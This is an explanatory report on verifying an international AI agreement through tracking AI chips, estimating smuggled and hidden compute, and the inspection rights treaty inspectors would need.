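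China is the most important exception to this concentration. SMIC, its largest chipmaker, has produced fairly advanced chips for Huawei since at least 2023 without EUV machines. It prints some layers several times instead, which is slow and wastes more dies. TSMC also made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. In September 2025, Huawei said that its next AI chips would use memory it had developed itself. That December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

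Chinese factories still buy a lot of foreign equipment. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress is considering the Match Act, which would restrict such sales further. The restrictions may slow Chinese production, but they also give China a stronger reason to replace its foreign suppliers. If it did, inspectors would have fewer sales records to work from.

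Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, and normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment to places outside the system. They consider this sufficient today because so few factories exist. But China would have to open SMIC's factories to inspectors or close some of its most valuable production lines, and it has agreed to neither.

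Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections at chip factories. Without inspections, a registry is only as accurate as the manufacturers' reports.

### Following one chip

No government keeps a chain of custody for AI chips, meaning an unbroken, checkable record of where each chip has been and who held it. The table outlines how one could work.

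| Step | Who records what | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | The chip factory records how many wafers of each design it starts and finishes | Compare the totals with machine logs, camera footage and deliveries of blank wafers |
| Testing and packaging | The packaging plant records working dies, rejected dies and finished chips | Count and test the rejects, and compare output with memory deliveries |
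| Unique identity | The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and a secret key | Ask a sample of chips to prove that they hold the right keys |
| Registry entry | The verification body records the chip's identity, type, owner and location | Check that the entries add up to the packaging plant's output |
| Sealed shipment | The sender records which chips are in each crate and the number on its seal | Examine the seal and contents on arrival |
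| Installation | The operator records the building, rack and slot | Find the chip there and check its key |
| Periodic checks | The operator confirms where its chips are | Check remotely, and visit a random sample |
| Resale | Seller and buyer both report the transfer | See the chip at the buyer's site before changing the registry |
| Destruction | The owner reports that it is retiring the chip | Identify the chip, watch a machine shred it and close the entry |

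#### Counting at the factory

An H100 die measures 814 square millimeters, so about 63 fit on a wafer. If 80 percent of them work, 1,000 wafers produce about 50,000 good dies. Inspectors can count wafers fairly easily, but they can't determine from the count how many dies work. If the factory claimed that only 75 percent worked, it could hide 3,150 working dies among the rejects. Those dies could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three months, so inspectors should test samples of the rejects and watch the rejects being destroyed.

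Memory deliveries provide a second check on the number of chips made. Each H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 50,000 chips use 250,000 stacks. If the memory makers delivered 265,000, the packaging plant has to show what happened to the other 15,000. Some may be in storage or have failed, but they could also be in 3,000 unreported chips. To hide those chips, a cheat would need false records from both the packaging plant and the memory makers, which are different companies, often in different countries.

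#### Giving the chip an identity

Anyone can copy a printed serial number, so the manufacturer can also store a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip and publish a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip uses its private key to calculate a signature for that number, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The random number is new each time, so replaying an old reply doesn't work.

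Baker and colleagues note that some versions of such security features are already common in AI chips because they help with cybersecurity. An inspectorate would also need to trust the manufacturer not to keep copies of the chips' private keys or give two chips the same key.

Most chips then go to another company, which builds them into servers. The sender and the recipient would both have to confirm this handover and every later one. If only the sender reports a delivery, chips can disappear on the way and each can blame the other.

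#### Checking the registry by sampling

Koopmanschap and Barten trace the idea of tracking chips from fabrication to installation partly to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to show which training run had produced each snapshot.

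Inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips because large training runs use many of them. Suppose a state has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 10,000. But they can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from collecting a large number of untracked chips.

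Inspectors can check the registry by sampling, as they would in a single data center, but they need a larger sample to find the same number of missing chips in a larger registry. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting that 5,000 chips are not at their registered locations, they would have to check about 1,200 of the chips if one state has registered 2 million, and about 12,000 if they sample a worldwide registry of 20 million. Inspectors can therefore save a lot of work by concentrating on one state or owner when they have a reason to. They also have to choose the chips themselves and arrive quickly, or the owner could move chips into place before each visit.

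Governments may not want a foreign inspectorate, or any spy who breaks into its registry, to know where all their computing power is. The registry could record only each chip's region, and the host could keep the exact address private until inspectors select that chip for a visit. The host would have to deposit a sealed copy of the addresses before the selection, because it could prepare if it knew in advance which chips would be selected.

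#### Retiring the chip

Even if inspectors watch the destruction of every chip reported as broken, they may not know which chips are being destroyed, because a broken chip may be unable to prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. An owner could send a dummy with the right serial number to the shredder and keep the real chip running. Inspectors would have to open a sample of the supposedly broken chips and look at the dies before shredding, since fragments are much harder to identify.

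### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back,

maximum distance = signal speed × delay / 2.

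Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most

200 × 4 / 2 = 400 kilometers away by fiber.

Some radio links are faster than fiber, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometers per millisecond, which gives a maximum distance of 600 kilometers. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The inspector can conclude that whatever signed the reply is not in mainland China.

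A long delay proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Inspectors can repeat the measurement and use the shortest delay, and they can use several servers to narrow down the area.

The method is better suited to export controls than to a treaty that requires states to declare their data centers. It can show that a chip has not been moved to another continent, but not whether it is in a declared data center or in a warehouse 20 kilometers away. A variation of 0.1 milliseconds in the time the chip takes to sign changes the estimated distance by 10 kilometers. Inspectors still have to visit a building, or install devices they trust there, to learn whether a chip is inside.

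Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the private key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer correctly while the real chip runs somewhere else. If every chip has its own key, a state that wants to hide 5,000 chips has to extract 5,000 keys. That would be slow if engineers had to open each chip in a laboratory, but a software flaw could let them read all the keys in an afternoon. Inspectors who visited the site would discover the deception because they would find an ordinary computer instead of the 5,000 chips listed in the registry.

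A chip may also fail to reply because its owner has unplugged it for repairs or is running it in a hidden data center with no outside connection. Some proposals would therefore make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new signed license. US Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Such licensing would make an unresponsive chip much less useful if its owner could not disable the restriction, but it would also give whoever issued the licenses great power over other countries' computing.

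### What governments and chipmakers have introduced

The United States is close to passing a tracking law, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law took effect to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

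On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval the Chip Security Act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the matter. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The act would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

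The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require location signals. According to Newsroom America's summary of the draft, the Commerce Department could choose inspections or statements from companies instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 version calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would let chip owners prepare for them. Rehman does not claim legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

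The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm this. Both accounts may be true, since a company can build a working location check without knowing whether a government could defeat it.

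Other measures add to the records a tracking system could use. An interim Commerce Department rule of 16 November requires companies to get a license before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The Senate has also passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from illegal chip exporters and require credible reports to be investigated within 60 days (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

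Nvidia's main tool is Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health of GPUs. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that delivered chips are where they should be.

The owner installs a program on its servers that sends data to Nvidia. In a technical description from May, Nvidia says the service also collects signed evidence from each chip, daily or on request, to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the service can monitor performance but cannot provide the same proof of identity.

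The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will check locations for government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

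Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's earlier count, and the world has more chips now. The new requirement will increase the number of GPUs covered, but it does not apply to American data centers or to chips from other manufacturers.

An AI treaty would have to cover those too. The American measures begin when a chip leaves the country or reaches a customer, so they would not detect working dies that a factory had reported as rejects. Their records also go to Nvidia and the US government, so China would be unlikely to accept them as proof of American compliance, or to put its own chips under the same system. Even if the American law works well, a treaty would need inspectors at both sides' factories and a registry that both governments could check.

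## Which chips would tracking miss, and would searching still be needed?

Inspectors who track chips from the factory can work out how many are missing by subtraction:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips located = chips unaccounted for.

Suppose factories have made a million chips since tracking began. Inspectors have watched 30,000 being shredded and found 962,000 where the registry lists them. The other 8,000 could be on a truck, in a scrapyard or in a hidden data center. But inspectors will never notice that a chip is missing if nobody recorded it when it was made.

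### Counting chips and weighing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for each plant that handles uranium or plutonium. They start with the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and what is still there, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". Even at a plant that diverts nothing, the remainder is rarely zero, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment. In 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium turned out to have built up this way in a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai, almost nine times the IAEA's 8-kilogram benchmark for one weapon.

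The problem grows with the size of the plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators measure it to within 1 percent, the error could be 80 kilograms, enough for ten weapons.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted individually and have serial numbers. Inspectors can't tell which gram of plutonium is missing, but if 8,000 tracked chips are missing, they have a list of those chips and the last company that signed for each.

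Nuclear inspectors can estimate their measurement errors by calibrating their scales, then calculate how large a discrepancy between recorded and measured material to expect by chance. Errors in a chip registry, however, come from clerical mistakes and from lies, such as labeling a crate of working chips as scrap, and calibration can't show how common those are. For chips made before tracking began, inspectors would have no registry to check.

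### The chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten write that 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist and that 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Their source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, gives these figures in H100-equivalents, which measure computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips. In early 2022, for example, Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100 chips, which came to only 47,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. One of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. An agreement may limit capacity, but inspectors have to find physical chips, so they would need a separate count of those.

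The total is also out of date. Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.6 times that of a year earlier. If capacity has kept growing at that rate, the total will be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

Some of this hardware is not yet running. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming about three months between sale and use. Inspectors who began work then might have found a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity in warehouses, on ships and in unfinished data centers. They would also have had to look for chips that manufacturers had made but not yet sold, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals.

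#### A known owner is not a known location

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore cover most of that capacity with five sets of company records.

But analysts estimate these figures from Nvidia's revenue, and nobody has followed individual chips to their owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using outside analysts' estimates. Nvidia may not know where the chips are either, since it often delivers them to a company that builds them into servers and resells them.

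Inspectors who correctly identify a chip's owner may still not know where the chip is, because a company based in one country may keep its chips in another. Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover location. In a separate database, Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate which countries the chips are in, and it places more than 70 percent of the capacity in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Inspectors need an address, though, and Epoch AI's survey of data centers provides one for less than half of the world's capacity.

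#### What a small error means

An error of 1 percent in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 202,000, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. If inspectors locate 19.9 million, 300,000 appear to be missing, but with a possible error of 1 percent in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from 98,000 to 502,000. For a total of 50 million, a 1 percent error is 500,000, as much as the whole hidden project in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

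Public estimates are not accurate to 1 percent. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category (*Changelog*, 2026). In most of the 90 percent intervals that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives for individual chip types, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

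A verification body should do better than a nonprofit that relies mainly on public information, because governments can order manufacturers and owners to hand over their records. Those records would greatly reduce the uncertainty about honest owners but would help less with owners who falsify them.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of this, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could exceed that limit, because a government could order a well-known company to set chips aside in secret, and those chips would be counted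 among the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that already have a named owner.

### How many chips have smugglers taken?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the restrictions on a large scale. This smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips can get past controls that rely on paperwork.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) simulated two smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers in other countries and ship them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order large quantities from server builders or chipmakers, and send on part of what they receive. Grunewald and Fist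 gave a 75 percent chance that only the shell companies mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5 percent chance that their whole framework was wrong. They then ran the model many times with different values for uncertain inputs, such as order size.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000, and the report combines the two estimates.

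| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are compatible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the CNAS work. All three also rely on much of the same journalism.

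The largest unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25 percent of it, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply a total of 520,000, while 10 percent would imply 1.3 million and 80 percent about 160,000. Smuggling has also been hard to forecast. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate for that year is eleven times as high.

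Trade statistics can help estimate smuggling without relying on detected cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in one large smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference could represent roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips if all the servers contained them, though some may not have.

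Analysts can also estimate how many chips a country has from the work its AI companies do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents this way, close to the 2.7 million Zakaria got by counting supplies. But the result assumes that 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment. At 30 percent it would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent 5.6 million. That range is too wide for this method to reveal a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, or even one of 500,000.

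#### What the cases show about tracking

In March 2026, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two colleagues. The three allegedly diverted servers containing Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The case involves $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. Later that month, authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

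Counting boxes to verify a registry could miss dummies like the alleged ones. To detect them, an inspector would have needed to get a signature from each chip or open some of the servers.

Another case is an almost exact example of the kind of discrepancy inspectors would have to resolve. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips could have been somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them went to China.

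Smaller purchases are harder to notice in any total. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report any transfer abroad of more than 100 controlled chips within three months. This rule would have caught the larger cases if the owners had told the truth, but a smuggler could stay below the limit by spreading transfers over time.

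Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, and most of them are probably doing ordinary commercial work in ordinary data centers. If China joined an agreement and declared them, inspectors could count them like any others. The parties could make this more likely by promising not to punish anyone for how they got the chips. Without such a promise, China would have to admit to several hundred thousand illegal imports or start the agreement with a false declaration.

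### Could a state make chips in secret?

A cluster of 10,000 chips takes about 200 wafers, at about 50 working H100 dies per wafer, and a large commercial factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. But a factory that makes 200 wafers needs nearly the same range of machines as one that makes 20,000. It has to print, etch and coat each wafer in hundreds of steps, and it needs extremely clean air, very pure water, special gases and a steady power supply. Most of the machines come from a few companies, whose engineers help maintain them. The state would also need 50,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a packaging line.

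Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today, and will remain so for some years, because it would be too large and complex. They think that if an agreement's compute threshold fell far enough, simpler chips would suffice and a secret factory would become feasible. Even then, they expect the factory to be larger and easier to detect than the data center that used its chips.

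They do not estimate what such a factory would cost or how much space it would take, but China's experience supports their view. Huawei has state support and no need to hide, yet Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A secret project would face the same shortages and also have to conceal its purchases. But these shortages result partly from American export controls, so an agreement that relaxed the controls in return for inspections would make a secret factory easier to equip.

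Misreported production at a known factory is the more realistic danger. A factory could easily hide two hundred wafers among tens of thousands unless inspectors compared its records with its deliveries and tested its rejects. A chipmaker can also be mistaken about who its customer is. The United States investigated TSMC after it made dies for Huawei, which had reportedly ordered them through another company. Even if TSMC had reported every die it made, the registry would have listed the wrong owner.

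### Gaming cards and other chips outside the definition

An agreement has to define which chips it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, and Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement's definition to exclude some chips, as American export controls do. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to people who play games, and no inspectorate could track them all.

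The best cards can still do AI work. Nvidia's RTX 4090, introduced in 2022, performs about a sixth as many operations per second as an H100 in a number format common in training, so a state would need about 60,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s. At up to 450 watts each, they would draw up to 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, which would make the site easier to notice from its heat and power use. Each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for an H100, and the cards lack fast direct connections to one another. These limits make them a poor choice for training a large model but matter less for running a smaller one.

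Consumer graphics cards are a limited gap in tracking at present. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the gap will widen as developers learn to train models over slow connections, which would make scattered consumer hardware more useful. Of the eight proposals they compare, only MIRI's draft treaty includes export controls on non-AI chips. Few customers have an innocent reason to buy 60,000 cards, so inspectors could watch for bulk purchases without tracking every gamer.

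Manufacturers may also design chips that fall just outside an agreement's definition of the chips it tracks. Nvidia developed its H20 to comply with American export controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. An agreement would need a quick way to revise its definition, and inspectors would then have to find any newly covered chips that companies had already sold.

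### How quickly do old chips stop mattering?

Plutonium made in 1960 is still usable in a weapon, but AI chips wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a data center chip at 3 to 6 years. The table shows how many chips from a hidden stock of 200,000 would remain at different assumed failure rates if the owner could not replace those that failed.

| Share that fails each year | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
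|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171,000 | 147,000 | 120,000 |
| 10% | 146,000 | 106,000 | 70,000 |
| 20% | 102,000 | 52,000 | 21,000 |

A hidden stock of chips would probably last longer than commercial experience suggests. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more computation with the same electricity, but a violator who cannot buy newer chips would not have that reason to retire old ones. Chips in storage barely wear. The violator could also repair broken servers with parts from others.

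Meanwhile, the rest of the world keeps buying better chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace to have about 200 million by the end of 2028, a tenfold increase (they call them chips, but Epoch AI's figures are in H100-equivalents). By then, 200,000 hidden H100s would have fallen from 1 percent of the total to 0.1 percent, even if none had failed.

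Old chips fall behind even faster at running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An Nvidia GB300 chip can do eight times as much of this work as an H200 from the previous generation, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These figures come from a model of the hardware, and in a test with one AI system, the GB300 ran at only about half the predicted speed.

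A hidden project can become more capable even as its share of chips shrinks, because better training methods can more than make up for failed chips. If a tenth of the hidden chips fail each year, 73 percent are left after three years. But if the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, as it did until 2023, it falls by a factor of about 23 over those three years. The surviving chips could then do the equivalent of 16 times what the full stock could do at the start. With a slower halving time of 14 months, the gain would still be about fourfold. Chip failures will therefore not make a hidden stock harmless unless the agreement also slows the spread of better methods.

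### Is searching needed only at the start?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if all new chips go into monitored facilities, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar sequence, in which inspectors locate the chips once and then keep them under observation. The logic is sound, because if no chips can leak out of the monitored system, the number of hidden chips can only fall.

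The first search may fail, though. A state that hides 200,000 chips from it will still have most of them three years later, and new evidence may appear in the meantime. Inspectors in Iraq needed four years to identify the center of the centrifuge program, and would probably have missed it if they had stopped searching after the first year.

The argument also requires tracking to be nearly perfect, because new production will soon far exceed the old stock. If the world adds 180 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 and 0.1 percent escape tracking, 180,000 will be missing, almost as many as a 1 percent error in the stock at the end of 2025. Small leaks already matter at current production rates. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a leak of 0.5 percent of those chips would have filled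 a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s in three months.

Every country with a chip factory would also have to take part, and the tracking system would have to prevent owners from removing working chips from the records by reporting them as scrap. Finally, the agreement's scope would have to stay the same. If governments lowered the compute threshold or extended the rules to gaming cards, the agreement would cover hardware that had been legal and unrecorded, and inspectors would have to search for it.

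So inspectors would still need to search, but good tracking would make the search smaller and more targeted. The largest search would come at the beginning, when they would have to locate tens of millions of H100-equivalents from incomplete sales records. After that, they could shift effort from looking for unknown sites in general to investigating specific discrepancies, such as a missing shipment or a seller's records that don't match the buyer's. They would still need some capacity to look for sites without such leads, because chips that a state hid before the first count may never cause a discrepancy.

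Governments can make the first search easier by starting to record chips before they agree on anything else. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, a registry opened a year before an agreement takes effect would cover about 60 percent of that capacity on the agreement's first day.

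## What rights would inspectors need to look for undeclared compute?

If a registry shows that 5,000 AI chips are missing, inspectors looking for them need the right to demand records, question people and enter buildings, including buildings whose owners say they contain no AI chips. Scher and colleagues drafted treaty articles that would give AI inspectors rights similar to those in the Additional Protocol. Their draft would also require states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

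| Right | What searchers would want | What the draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Wider declarations | Building plans, power contracts, orders for cooling equipment, chip purchases | A register of chips, with their identifiers, locations and connections |
| Entry to any building on a declared campus | Access without prior suspicion | Inspection of declared facilities, with no separate rule for their neighbors |
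| Entry to suspected places elsewhere | Access at short notice | Access within 24 hours, if the United States and China both approve |
| Records | Electricity, customs and sales data | "Timely access" to relevant records while states gather their chips into declared facilities |
| Interviews | Questions to builders, suppliers and operators | Interviews with AI researchers |
| Whistleblower protection | A safe way to report a hidden site | Confidential channels, a ban on retaliation, and asylum |

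### Declarations and records

A state would have 120 days to submit its register and would then update it every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve it. Police who stopped a truck carrying AI chips in an unapproved transfer would therefore have found a violation, wherever the truck was going.

The register does not cover buildings, cooling equipment or power contracts. If a state also had to report large power connections and orders for industrial chillers, it would have to omit a hidden site from several lists, and utilities and equipment makers would have their own copies of the information. The declaration would be much longer, however, and most of it would be about hotels and factories.

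The draft also doesn't specify which records are "relevant", so a state could dispute each request. Negotiators could avoid this by naming the records in the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data fairly readily because it is less sensitive than other intelligence. They consider the data very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but don't list it as useful at 1,000 or below. They rate sales records as very useful at every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, and suggest that inspectors check samples.

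*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al.) proposes comparing customs records with declared capacity. If a region's declared data centers have room for 20,000 chips and its ports have received 30,000, the difference needs an explanation. The paper also proposes that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. A state could evade these checks by making its own chips, buying through shell companies, or putting the data center inside a power plant, where its electricity use is harder to notice.

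### Checking a building against its plans

IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear plant's drawings with the actual building, starting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centers.

The operator would hand over its drawings before construction began. Inspectors would check the cables and pipes before workers buried them, and return before the walls and ceilings were closed. Once the building was finished, they would measure every room and add up the floor area. Suppose the outside dimensions imply 12,000 square meters, but the rooms, corridors and walls add up to only 11,500. The missing 500 square meters could hold about 2,500 chips, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 fit in 2,000 square meters.

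Inspectors can also compare power readings. If the building draws 22.5 megawatts from the grid and the meters inside account for 20, the other 2.5 megawatts would be enough to run those 2,500 chips. Extra transformers prove little by themselves, because data centers normally have spares. Inspectors also have good reason to check the trenches, because an operator could supply the hidden room through a separate underground cable.

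Many data centers will already exist when an agreement begins. Inspectors could measure their rooms and power use, but would have to rely on old drawings and satellite images for anything under the floor. Baker and colleagues treat design checks as a supplement to other methods. Design checks can reveal a hidden hall in a known building, but not a data center somewhere else.

### Entering other buildings

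An AI agreement needs the Additional Protocol's rule that inspectors can ask to enter any building on a declared site. Without it, an operator could put undeclared chips in the building next door. The agreement should also define the site's boundary. One option is to include every building that shares a substation, a cooling plant or a private data cable with the declared one.

For suspected sites elsewhere, Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party could request one on the basis of credible information, but under the draft an inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council." The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

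The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a council stop an inspection but doesn't require the council to approve one. The draft's rule is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to let two rivals check each other. Both would still have their own intelligence services, and the draft expects each to run an independent verification effort, but intelligence officers have no right to enter a site.

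The draft also forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede satellites and other national means of verification. Hiding a data center could therefore be a violation even before anyone knew what was in it. But the accuser would have to show intent, and a government could claim, as Iran does about its nuclear plants, that it built underground for protection.

Baker and colleagues expect less from searches of suspected sites than from whistleblowers or chip tracking, partly because a state can spread its training over many small sites. A tip may also name a town without identifying a building. For such cases, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, according to Wasil and colleagues. The AI draft includes no comparable right to search a wide area.

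### Interviews and whistleblowers

Electricians, cooling engineers and equipment dealers may know about a hidden data center without knowing anything about AI. The draft's article on interviews covers only researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in related fields. An appendix recommends also interviewing technicians and hardware sellers, with foreign inspectors doing so mainly as a spot check. The treaty text would have to cover them explicitly. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed topics to protect secrets. Inspectors could still ask contractors whether they had installed equipment at any data center missing from the declaration.

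The draft's protection for whistleblowers is broader. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, and makes retaliation a breach of the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards protect informants from their own governments. They are more hesitant about paying whistleblowers, because governments may see this as bribing citizens to betray their country.

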